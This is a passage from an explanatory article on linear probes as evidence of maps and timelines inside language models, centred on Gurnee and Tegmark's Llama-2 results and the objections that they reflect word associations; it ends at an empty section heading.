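# Linear probes as evidence of world representations in language models: what a decodable coordinate shows

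## What a linear probe is and what it is used to claim

A linear probe is a linear regression or linear classifier that researchers fit to a neural network's activations to predict a labelled property of its input. Fitting the probe does not change the network. Researchers have used linear probes on language models trained only on text to predict the latitude of a named city and the year of a historical figure's death. Some take this as evidence that such a model contains something like a map and a timeline. Others attribute the predictions to associations between words, to the fitting of the probe, or to information that is present in the network but does not affect its output.

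### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that the network holds at a given layer and token is an activation. In a transformer, the dominant architecture for language models, every layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one token position to another, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part reads the current vector and adds its own output to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as

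$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the activations after layer $\ell$. The running total is the residual stream.

In Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, an activation has 4,096 entries in the smallest version and 8,192 in the largest. A single entry need not mean anything, because nothing in the residual stream singles out individual entries. As Barez and colleagues explain, a property may lie along any direction in the space, spread over thousands of entries. A probe is a way of finding such a direction from examples.

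### From place names to a score

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) describe the best-known application to geography in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. Their world dataset holds 39,585 names of cities, lakes, buildings and other places, each with its true coordinates. They ran every name through the model, in some runs after a short prompt, and saved the residual-stream activation at the name's last token for every layer. The choice of token matters because these models process text from left to right, so the activation can draw on the whole name only at the last token. The activation at "Los", for example, is the same for Los Angeles and Los Alamos.

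For one layer, the saved activations form a matrix $A$ with one row per name and one column per entry of the activation. The true coordinates form a second matrix $Y$, with a column for latitude and a column for longitude (for dates, a single column of years). The researcher sets some names aside and uses the rest to find a matrix of weights $W$ that turns activations into coordinates. The usual method is ridge regression:

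$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y.$$

In the middle expression, the first term is the sum of squared errors and the second is a penalty on large weights, with strength $\lambda$. On the right, $A^\top$ is $A$ with rows and columns swapped, and $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. $A^\top A$ describes how the entries of the activations vary together, and $A^\top Y$ describes how each entry varies with the coordinates. The formula has no constant term, and it doesn't need one if the average of every column of $A$ and $Y$ is subtracted beforehand.

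With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary least squares, which works badly here. For the largest Llama-2 model, the probe has 8,192 weights for latitude alone. If there are fewer training names than weights, infinitely many choices of $W$ can fit the training names perfectly, and even with more names, a fit without the penalty also fits noise in the sample. The penalty selects one solution and keeps its weights small. Gurnee and Tegmark chose $\lambda$ by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each candidate value, they predicted each training name from a fit to all the others, then kept the value that predicted best.

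The probe then predicts coordinates for the names it has never met, $\hat Y = A\hat W$, and the usual score is $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}.$$

Here $y_i$ is a true value, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction for it and $\bar y$ is the mean of the true values. Suppose three held-out cities lie at latitudes 10, 30 and 50, and the probe predicts 14, 30 and 46. The squared errors add up to 16 + 0 + 16 = 32. Guessing the mean, 30, for every city would give 400 + 0 + 400 = 800. So $R^2$ is 1 − 32/800 = 0.96. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the mean scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

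$R^2$ depends on how spread out the test items are. Errors of the same size on cities at 28, 30 and 32 degrees, say predictions of 24, 30 and 36, would give 1 − 32/8 = −3, so a probe can score high on the whole world and still place cities poorly within any one country. A wrong offset also lowers $R^2$. Predictions of 40, 60 and 80 for the first three cities have the right order and spacing but score about −2.4. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the predictions with the order of the true values, would be a perfect 1 in that case. On the largest Llama-2 model, the world probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.91 on held-out names, and the dispute is about scores like this.

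### Where probes come from, and why they are linear

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, that trained classifiers on static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector computed from the words it tends to occur near. The word "probe" in this sense goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio worked on image recognition and compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of validation images. The error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% after the last block.

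A linear probe measures how easily an answer can be extracted from a layer. This ease grows with depth, even though a layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layer that feeds it. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between information and ease of extraction with a photograph of a lion and a hexadecimal printout of the image file. The printout holds more information, but a person can recognize the lion quickly only from the photograph.

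One objection to linear probes, which Belinkov attributes to Pimentel and colleagues, is that the most powerful probe available gives the best estimate of how much information a network has about a property. That is right for measuring information, but the network computes its activation for "Lyon" from the name "Lyon", so the activation cannot carry more information about the city's location than the name does. The interesting possibility is that the network has put the location into a convenient form, and a powerful probe might do that conversion itself. A linear probe has less room to do so, though it has some, and researchers use control tasks with meaningless labels to measure how much it can learn unaided. A good score can also occur without training the network. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that passing the images through random, untrained layers cut the probe's error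 from 8% to 2%.

The network could also use information that is encoded linearly. Attention and the MLP both begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so the next layer could in principle extract in one step anything that a linear probe can extract.

The preference is based on a broader conjecture, the linear representation hypothesis, that networks store features as directions in activation space. If $\phi$ is the direction for some feature, $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the feature is present in the activation $h$. For a coordinate probe, the latitude column of $\hat W$ is a candidate for such a direction. An early motivation was the finding that in some word vectors "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as though one direction represented gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits Elhage and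 colleagues (2022) with popularising the term, and adopts Smith's (2024) distinction between a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, and a weak version, that some are.

The strong version appears to be false. Several language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. Any counterexample to the weak version can be dismissed as one of the features it never covered, so Lee and colleagues argue that the hypothesis becomes testable only once it names a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. They illustrate why the dataset matters with GloVe, a set of word vectors that solved 75% of analogy problems on one test and under 30% on a larger one. Gurnee and Tegmark note that nearly all earlier evidence for linear features concerned yes-or-no or categorical properties, whereas latitude and dates are continuous.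 Longitude poses a further problem for the regression, because 179° east and 179° west are neighbours on the globe but lie at opposite ends of the scale.

### Four claims

A good score on held-out names may serve as evidence for four separate claims: that the quantity is decodable, that its arrangement comes from the model rather than from the probe's labels, that the arrangement goes beyond what word associations provide, and that the model uses it. The dispute over maps and timelines in language models is mostly about which of these claims a given result supports.

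Decodability, the modest claim, means that a specified kind of probe can predict the quantity from the activations on items outside its training set. A high held-out $R^2$ establishes this for the model, layer and names tested. A low score is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing or may be present in a form the probe cannot read.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model itself arranges places this way, because the probe is trained on true coordinates, which already contain a map. Gurnee and Tegmark describe this problem themselves. Suppose a network has a separate yes-or-no feature for each country and no other geographical features. A linear probe can weight the feature for France by the average latitude of French places, do the same for every other country, and add up the results. With longitude handled the same way, the probe places every town at the centre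 of its country. That is accurate enough on a world scale to give a high $R^2$, even though the network represents only which country each town is in and the probe learned where the countries are from its training labels.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer formal conditions that help with the remaining two. They require a simple function, such as a linear probe, that maps the activations to a simplified description of the world. They call the result "learned" only if no equally simple function could have obtained the same description from the network's input. This condition is strict because counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of many facts, including geographical ones, so a network that began with such counts would have had little left to learn. Li and colleagues write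 that more work would be needed to show that Gurnee and Tegmark's maps are learned in this sense.

How hard this is for the maps depends on what counts as the input. When the probe is applied, the network has received only a name, and the spelling of "Lyon" has no linear relation to a latitude. The counts exist only across the training text as a whole, so the network must at least have gathered them. A sceptic can accept this and still say that gathering word statistics does not amount to modelling the world. The claim therefore means little unless the comparison is with a predictor that has access to the same statistics.

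Probing alone cannot show whether a model uses the information that a probe decodes. Li and colleagues point out that an activation might have two parts, one of which contains a perfect map while later layers read only the other. Researchers test for use with an intervention, changing the activation during processing and observing the output. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which the activity of one neuron tracked the reviewer's mood. Holding that neuron at zero made the network write negative text, and holding it at one made it write positive text. For geography, a researcher would shift a city's decoded position and check whether the model's answers about distances or neighbouring towns change to match.

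Evidence that a model uses what a probe finds does not show that the model has a map, or the reverse. A model could always rely on country labels without having a map, and a coordinate that comes entirely from word statistics could still affect the model's answers. There is less disagreement than the argument sometimes suggests about whether a probe's success shows use. Gurnee and Tegmark state, in describing their method, that good predictions do not imply that the model uses what the probe finds.

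### What "world model" means

Some of the disagreement is about what *world model* means. The term has a fairly exact meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems to act for reward. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) defines it as three probability distributions. The central one, $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, gives the probability of each next state given the current state and an action. The other two cover the system's observations and rewards. Usage is looser elsewhere. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no universally accepted definition and notes that researchers apply the label both to video generators that don't model actions and to the internal representations of language models.

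The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, uses "model" in the tradition of classical AI. He cites Alan Turing's chess program of the late 1940s, which kept a model of the game and updated it after every move. Li and colleagues require much less. Under their definition, the network only has to represent the current state of the world in some nontrivial way, and it need not be able to simulate what an action would do. But their definition is stricter than judging by performance, because it depends on how the system works inside. They would not say that a program has a model of tic-tac-toe if it plays back perfect positions from a lookup table.

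Anyone who uses "world model" in the reinforcement-learning sense, or in Marcus's, can accept every result in Gurnee and Tegmark's paper and still deny that it shows a world model, because a fixed latitude for Paris involves no actions and nothing to update. Gurnee and Tegmark would agree on this point, since they describe their spatial and temporal representations as ingredients of a world model and say that these do not amount to a dynamic causal one.

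## The case that language models contain a map and a timeline

Gurnee and Tegmark released their study in October 2023 and presented it in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their evidence includes the score of 0.91 on world places and tests on smaller regions and three kinds of dates. They also checked several ways in which a high score could mislead.

### The six datasets

The world dataset comes from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark kept towns, natural features and structures whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views in 2018–2020, a rough sign that the name would have appeared in a language model's training data. The United States dataset adds counties, postal codes and colleges. The New York City dataset takes its schools, churches, bridges and public housing from the city's open data.

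For dates, they used people who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000; songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020; and New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020. Many titles are generic, so they added the creator's name to each, as in "Stephen King's It". A probe could then learn an artist's active years from a song in the training data and apply them to another in the test data, so they put all of each creator's works in one set or the other.

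The table gives the held-out $R^2$ at a layer 60% of the way through each Llama-2 model. Each model's name includes its size in billions of parameters (the values that training adjusts).

| Dataset | Items | Target | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B | Llama-2-70B, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude, longitude | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | latitude, longitude | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
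| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude, longitude | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Artworks | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Barenholtz (2026) replicated the main results in *World Properties without World Models*, repeating the world and historical-figure tests on the released data and getting scores of 0.87 and 0.78 for Llama-2-7B. He also reports the errors in kilometres and years, which are larger than the scores might suggest. The median error was about 760 km on a subset of about 6,000 held-out places, a little more than the distance from Paris to Marseille. For historical figures, it was 95 years over a range of nearly 2,800 years.

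Some place names reveal part of their location. About a quarter of the world places came with a state or province, such as "Dallas County, Iowa", and Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote these as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not read the activation at the word "Iowa". The activation at the end of the name can still contain information from that word. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much the spelling reveals by predicting coordinates from counts of short character sequences in each name, without a language model. The predictions reached an $R^2$ of 0.61 for the world, 0.46 for the United States and 0.33 for New York City.

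Llama-2 scores well above the spelling baseline on the world and the United States. On New York, the largest model's score of 0.359 falls within the baseline's 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37, and the smallest model's score falls below it. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed the low New York scores to the obscurity of the places, and they read the improvement in the largest model as a sign that still larger ones could form detailed models of individual cities. Garg's baseline removes most of the support for that suggestion, because borough names and numbers in the strings could account for the whole score.

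### Layers and model size

On every dataset, the score rises smoothly through roughly the first half of the layers and then levels off. Gurnee and Tegmark connect this with earlier research on how language models recall facts, in which MLPs in the early and middle layers supply information about a subject, typically at the last token of its name. On this account, as the model processes "Lyon", successive layers add information about the city learned in training, including something about where it is.

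Gurnee and Tegmark began at layer 1, so their curves don't show how much a probe could decode before any processing. Barenholtz added layer 0, where each token still has the fixed vector that the model assigns to it. For Llama-2-7B, a probe on the last token's vector reached an $R^2$ of 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for both at layer 24. The last token is often only a fragment of the name, but averaging the fixed vectors of all the name's tokens raised the layer-0 scores only to 0.53 and 0.60, so most of the improvement comes from what the layers do with the name. This is some of the better evidence for Gurnee and Tegmark's view, although the layers may have added only information about which country the place is in, which would also raise the score.

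Larger models do better throughout the table. The improvement is small for world places, where the smallest model already scores 0.881, and large for headlines, where $R^2$ rises from 0.564 to 0.746. Gurnee and Tegmark also probed smaller open models from the Pythia family. In Barenholtz's rerun, Pythia-2.8B scored 0.74 on world places and 0.70 on historical figures, below Llama-2-7B on both. The two families also differ in training, so comparing models within Llama-2 gives better evidence of the effect of size.

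### Nonlinear probes

A linear probe could score well on a quantity that the model stores along a gentle curve, because a straight line is often a fair approximation to one. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore fitted a second kind of probe, a small neural network with 256 neurons:

$$\hat y = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, which lets the second probe fit curves that a linear probe cannot. If the curvature mattered, the second probe should score clearly higher.

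The nonlinear probe did not consistently beat the linear one. Across three models and six datasets, it scored higher nine times and lower nine times, and it never gained more than 0.02. Gurnee and Tegmark call this strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, "or at the very least are linearly decodable". The qualification is reasonable, because a more carefully fitted nonlinear probe might have gained somewhat more. On headlines with Llama-2-7B, the nonlinear probe scored 0.467, compared with 0.564 for the linear probe. A network of this kind can imitate a linear function, so a drop that large means it was fitted badly.

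*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports a different result for models trained on descriptions of how places lie relative to one another. Linear probes recovered the coordinates, but nonlinear probes were more accurate. Linear probes also did poorly at predicting the distance between two places from their combined activations, with an $R^2$ of 0.20. The distance result is not evidence against linear coordinates, because distance on a flat map is $\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2+(y_1-y_2)^2}$, which is not a linear function of the four coordinates. A linear probe would predict it poorly even if the model stored both positions perfectly. The nonlinear probes' greater accuracy on the coordinates themselves is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that how linear the representation is may depend on the model and its training text.

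### Changing the prompt

Gurnee and Tegmark next tested whether probes could recover a place's location only when the prompt asked for it. They compared the bare name with a prompt that asked for the latitude and longitude, and, for US and New York places, with prompts that mentioned the region. These changes made little difference to the probes' accuracy.

The researchers had reason to expect a probe to work on a city's name alone. The text after "Lyon" could be about the city's location, its food or its football club, so training should favour an activation that helps with any of them. A probe that succeeds on the bare name is therefore picking up something the model computes by default, which makes the researchers' question less likely to have produced the result.

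Other changes did affect the scores. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them by more than Gurnee and Tegmark expected. Writing the names in capitals also lowered them, though less, probably because it breaks a name into unfamiliar tokens. For headlines, the activation at a full stop added after the text gave better predictions than the activation at the last word, perhaps because the model gathers information about a sentence at its final punctuation. So the location can be decoded even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, but how well still depends on the surrounding text. Gurnee and Tegmark call the representations "fairly robust", which seems right.

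### Transfer between kinds of places

A probe could score well on towns, lakes and buildings together even if the model encoded coordinates separately for each type of place. Suppose the activation for a city contains its latitude multiplied by a direction $u$, the activation for a landmark contains its latitude multiplied by a direction $v$, and $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular. A probe trained on both could add $u$ and $v$ and predict both well, so we couldn't tell from its score that the model has no shared direction for latitude. A probe trained only on cities would learn $u$ and, since $u^\top v = 0$, would predict the same latitude for every landmark.

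This gives a test. Gurnee and Tegmark removed one type of item from the training data, trained the probe on the rest and scored it on the missing type. They scored it by *proximity error*, because an error in kilometres means different things in different places. A miss of 500 km on the East Coast of the United States is serious, and in Siberia it matters less. For item $i$, with true position $y_i$ and predicted position $\hat y_i$, the proximity error is the share of all $n$ predictions that lie closer to the true position than the item's own prediction does:

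$$\mathrm{PE}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[d(\hat y_j, y_i) < d(\hat y_i, y_i)\big].$$

Here $d$ is distance, and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. If 100 of 1,000 predictions are closer to Lyon than the prediction for Lyon is, the proximity error for Lyon is 0.1. A perfect prediction scores 0, and random predictions average 0.5.

In each cell of the next table, the first number is the average error when the training data included the type in question, and the second is the error when it did not.

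| Dataset | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.120 / 0.151 | 0.117 / 0.147 | 0.113 / 0.147 |
| US places | 0.206 / 0.262 | 0.197 / 0.259 | 0.173 / 0.203 |
| New York City places | 0.313 / 0.367 | 0.310 / 0.377 | 0.266 / 0.322 |
| Historical figures | 0.164 / 0.168 | 0.153 / 0.159 | 0.149 / 0.149 |
| Artworks | 0.224 / 0.305 | 0.207 / 0.283 | 0.159 / 0.271 |
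| Headlines | 0.199 / 0.289 | 0.171 / 0.266 | 0.144 / 0.219 |

For world places in Llama-2-70B, the error rises from 0.113 to 0.147, well below the 0.5 expected if each type of place had its own perpendicular direction. The error does not rise for historical figures. These results are strong evidence against the idea that the model represents latitude in an unrelated way for each type of place.

Transfer is weakest for artworks, where the largest model's error rises by about 70%, and it is also weak for headlines. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the rank correlation for artworks remained high, and they suspect a wrong offset. Songs, films and books are spread differently over the decades, so a probe trained without films may put films in the right order but at the wrong dates. New York has a high error in both conditions, so there was little accuracy to transfer.

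Gurnee and Tegmark never left out the type that made up most of the data, so the world probe always trained on towns and the artworks probe always trained on songs. More importantly, a probe that had learned only which country each place is in would also transfer between types, because a French town and a French lake share a country. They recognized this and also tested probes on whole countries and centuries missing from the training data.

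### Fewer dimensions

A probe with thousands of weights for each coordinate can memorize a good deal. It could also rely on a trace so faint that it accounts for almost none of the activation. Gurnee and Tegmark addressed both concerns with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The first component $v_1$ is the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. They replaced each activation $h$ by its first $k$ components,

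$$h \mapsto (v_1^\top h,\; v_2^\top h,\; \dots,\; v_k^\top h),$$

and trained a probe on these $k$ numbers. The components depend only on the activations and not on the coordinates, so this step cannot smuggle in a map. For small $k$ the probe has hundreds of times fewer weights than the original.

A few dozen components were enough to recover much of the rank order, while $R^2$ rose more slowly as $k$ increased. Gurnee and Tegmark conclude from this gap that space and time must account for a substantial share of the variation in the activations, or they would not show up in the leading components. They also conclude that the model probably has its own coordinate system, in which places are already in roughly the right order, and that the probe uses its additional weights to convert that system into degrees or years. The first several components mainly separated the types of items, which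 would explain why a handful was not enough.

The first conclusion is well supported, at least for these names, but the second is one of several possible readings. The country a place is in should also account for much of the variation in a worldwide list of places, and a probe that recovers the country from a few dozen components would get the rough order of latitudes right too.

### What Gurnee and Tegmark claim

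The wording of the claim changed between versions. The abstract of the first version ended with the view that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". *Do language models have an internal world model?* (2023) reproduces the posts in which Gurnee announced the paper and wrote of "a literal map of the world inside the activations of Llama-2". The first version also concluded that predicting the next token is enough for a model to learn such a map, if the model is large enough and has enough data.

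Critics mostly responded to this version of the claim. In *muddles about models*, Marcus quoted the sentence about literal world models and wrote that he had "little doubt in the results" but sharply disagreed with the argument, because correlations with space or time are not "causal, semantic models". A higher $R^2$ would therefore not have answered his objection.

In the published version, Gurnee and Tegmark claim only "the basic ingredients of a world model", not a dynamic causal one. Their abstract still contrasts "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" with "more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world", and reports evidence for the second. The revision answers much of Marcus's objection but leaves open a different one, that the statistics of text might be enough to produce these scores.

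Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model uses a hierarchical mesh, a set of reference points at several levels of detail, and represents each place as a combination of the nearest points at each level. It might represent Lyon by combining points for western Europe, France and the Rhône valley. Larger models would have more points and finer levels. If this is right, the distinction between a map and a set of regional labels is less sharp, because a coarse mesh behaves like a list of countries and becomes more like a coordinate system as it gets finer. The experiments described so far do not show how fine the mesh is. Gurnee and Tegmark also report individual neurons that respond to location or date, which they offer as evidence that the models use this information.

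### Newer models

There are few direct replications, and Barenholtz's used models from 2023. Studies of newer models have mostly asked neighbouring questions.

*The Other Mind* (2025) probed models from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families while they judged how similar two years were. The probes predicted several kinds of distance between the years. In the smaller Llama models, they best predicted logarithmic distance, in which equal steps in years do not count equally. In the larger ones, a logarithmic distance measured from a reference year became about as easy to decode in the final layers. In several large models, probes could also predict how many characters must change to turn one year into the other, which depends on how dates are written. These results support the claim that newer models contain a decodable timeline, but they complicate its form because probes can decode more than one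 scale at once.

Positions that a model must work out from the prompt are harder to decode than positions it can recall. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports results from linear probes on models given spatial tasks in text. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, $R^2$ peaked at 0.37 for the relative positions of objects and at about 0.25 for coordinates after a series of instructions. Both peaks were in the middle layers, and the scores fell sharply towards the final layers. The high scores for cities therefore do not imply that the same model has a spatial representation it can apply to any scene.

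Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B to describe locations in Los Angeles and London from their coordinates, using text from Airbnb listings. They call the results of probes at successive layers consistent with a spatially organized representation. But the models had been trained on coordinates, so the results are little evidence of what models learn from ordinary text. Without that training, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B gave worse descriptions than a baseline that picked one at random from the listings. Results for New York also suggested that knowledge of whole countries does not extend to the layout of a city.

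Tests of models' answers, without probes, also suggest that their geographic knowledge is better at coarse scales. *GPSBench* (2026) includes a task that links coordinates to places. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, was right 96.5% of the time for countries, 72.9% for provinces and 23.0% for cities. GPT-5.1 scored 81.1%, 61.2% and 12.9%, and all 14 models tested showed the same decline. Small changes to the coordinates made little difference, which is evidence against the models having memorized particular strings of digits. A model's activations can contain information that its answers don't show, so the low city scores do not rule out finer information inside. But they are a reason not to assume that newer models have a detailed map just because probes on older models scored 0.9 on the world.

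### Ordering texts without a trained probe

*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) is the study most directly relevant to Gurnee and Tegmark's claim, though it uses a different method. It examines commercial embedding models from Voyage AI, OpenAI and Google, which turn a whole text into a single vector, mainly for use in search. Customers receive the vector but cannot access the layers inside the model.

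Instead of fitting a regression to thousands of labelled examples, Feuerstein and colleagues chose a few pairs of examples from opposite ends of a scale, such as early and late speeches. They added up the differences within the pairs to get an axis, and scored every other text $c$ by the cosine of the angle between its vector and that axis:

$$d = \sum_{(p_1,p_2)\in P} (p_1 - p_2), \qquad \mathrm{score}(c) = \frac{c^\top d}{\|c\|\,\|d\|}.$$

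$P$ is the set of pairs. A text scores high if its vector is more like the first members of the pairs than like the second. The method gives an order and no dates or degrees, so they measured success with Kendall's $\tau$, which compares every possible pair of items:

$$\tau = \frac{2(C-D)}{n(n-1)},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs in the right order, $D$ the number in the wrong order and $n$ the number of items. A random order gives about 0. A $\tau$ of 0.8 means that 90% of the pairs are in the right order.

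With two pairs of example places and a Google model, the ordering of well-known place names had a $\tau$ of 0.615 for latitude and 0.795 for longitude. With three pairs of example speeches, a Voyage model ordered US State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 with a $\tau$ of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for an older OpenAI model. The speech results deserve some caution because there is only about one speech a year, so the six that define the axis are a sizeable part of the data. For a larger collection of news from 2020 to 2025, Feuerstein and colleagues excluded the examples from the scoring and still found high correlations. They also built axes from random days, and the correlations were far higher when they labelled the days early and late in their true order than when they assigned the labels at random.

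These results strengthen Gurnee and Tegmark's case where ordinary probes are weak. A method given only two pairs of places cannot learn the positions of dozens of countries from them, as a probe might from thousands of labelled places, so most of the order it recovers must already be present in the vectors. The recovered positions are fairly crude, though. The method placed the Statue of Liberty far from New York, possibly because the name consists of common words and the statue has many replicas.

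Because longitude is circular, Feuerstein and colleagues divided populated places from Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset into three arcs and built a separate axis for each. They got a $\tau$ of 0.788 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.451 from Budapest to Tokyo, and 0.848 from Tokyo to Manhattan, across the 180° line. They suggest that the model may represent longitude as a circle. Three separate axes can't show that the arcs join into a circle, and the researchers are working on a direct test.

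The results for time give weaker support for a timeline. An axis built from examples from one period ordered the dates within that period well but did not extend to earlier or later dates. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the order is local and reflects changes in what people were writing about, rather than a universal axis of time. They also name shifts in topic, jargon and grammar as possible explanations. The order still emerged in preliminary tests that masked years, events and people's names, but the remaining vocabulary also changes from one period to the next.

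## The case that decoded coordinates come from word associations

Marcus replied to Gurnee and Tegmark in October 2023 that a correlation between where cities are and what people write about them is "no substitute for a map". Dallas and Austin both appear in sentences about Texas, and Chicago and Milwaukee in sentences about the Great Lakes. A program that only counts which words occur together can therefore learn which cities are near each other.

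Marcus also passed on a comparison from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati. The number of Google hits for a phrase correlates to some degree with physical facts, but nobody serious thinks that Google Search has a model of physics. For Marcus, a model has to support reliable inferences on new questions. Someone who understands maps can work out from a map of an invented world which territory a traveller must cross between two kingdoms. A decodable latitude is not evidence that a language model could do the same.

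Some of Marcus's supporting evidence is weaker. Gurnee and Tegmark's world map puts several North American cities in the Atlantic, a mistake that Marcus says no competent person would make. But the points on that map are a probe's predictions, and least squares pulls uncertain predictions towards the average of the training data, which for an American city lies far to the east. The errors may therefore come from the probe rather than the model. Ernie Davis, a computer scientist whom Marcus consulted, objected that longitude in this "model" runs from −180 to 180 and never joins up, but this may also reflect the probe, since Gurnee and Tegmark chose that scale for the regression. Davis also suggested asking a model for distances to the misplaced cities, which would test whether it uses the positions.

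Marcus's other claim, which matters more for interpreting probes, was that the finding was not new. He pointed to text-based maps from 2009 and 2017. Gurnee and Tegmark's models were trained on text, so whatever they contain about Lyon came from text. Sceptics claim further that fixed associations between words are enough to produce the scores, without any processing of context or anything one would call a map. Researchers can test this by running the same kind of probe on the associations alone.

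### Maps from text before large language models

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested the idea that "cities that are located together are debated together". They studied 50 large US cities using samples of articles that three newspapers published between 1994 and 1996. Memphis and Nashville may never appear in the same paragraph of a small sample, so counting how often two cities appear together would be of little use. They therefore used latent semantic analysis, which gives two words similar vectors if they occur with similar words, even if the two never occur together.

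The method starts from a matrix $X$ with a row for every word and a column for every paragraph. Each entry is a weighted count of how often the word occurs in the paragraph. For the *New York Times* sample, $X$ had 53,263 rows and 35,299 columns. A singular value decomposition then splits it into three matrices,

$$X = U\Sigma V^\top,$$

where the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ measure how much each dimension contributes. Keeping only the 300 largest leaves every word with a vector of 300 numbers, its row in the shortened $U$. Louwerse and Zwaan calculated the cosine between the vectors of every pair of cities and gave the resulting 50-by-50 table to multidimensional scaling, a procedure that looks for positions on a flat surface at which similar cities lie close together. They brought in the true coordinates only at the end, to see how well the two axes of the layout matched longitude and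 latitude.

The table gives the correlations. The last column comes from a regression that treats each position as a point in two dimensions.

| Source of the estimates | Longitude | Latitude | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.607 | 0.322 | 0.529 |
| *New York Times* | 0.286 | 0.403 | 0.277 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.324 | 0.437 | 0.427 |
| Short word sequences from the web | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
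| 28 students in Memphis | 0.806 | 0.829 | 0.562 |

These maps are crude. A correlation of 0.607 corresponds to 37% of the variance in longitude, and the weakest newspaper result, 0.286, corresponds to 8%. The students, who marked the cities on a nearly blank sheet, did much better on each axis. The maps also varied with the newspaper used, and the one from the *Los Angeles Times* had larger errors in the West than those from the two New York papers.

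Newspaper articles often open with a city followed by its state, so the analysis could have placed Memphis and Nashville close together just because "Tennessee" follows both. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated it on a trillion words of web text, counting only how often two city names appeared within four or five words of each other. The correlations were about the same size, so the newspaper format is unlikely to explain them. However, direct counts needed far more text to produce similar correlations, as the web corpus was about 250,000 times larger than the newspaper samples.

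Multidimensional scaling has an advantage over a probe because it never receives coordinates, so its layout cannot come from the labels. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish a map from its mirror image, and Gatti et al. (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, emphasize that text-based maps of this kind gave no absolute positions. According to *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Louwerse and Benesh extended the approach to novels in 2012 and recovered a map of Middle-earth from *The Lord of the Rings*.

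Psychologists disagreed about how much the 2009 results showed. Recchia (2014) took them as a sign that people who relied on language statistics alone would have fairly unreliable mental maps. Gatti et al., by contrast, argued that a geographical map does not strictly require any spatial computation. If they are right, a map-like result is not by itself evidence that the system that produced it processes space.

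### Early probes on word vectors

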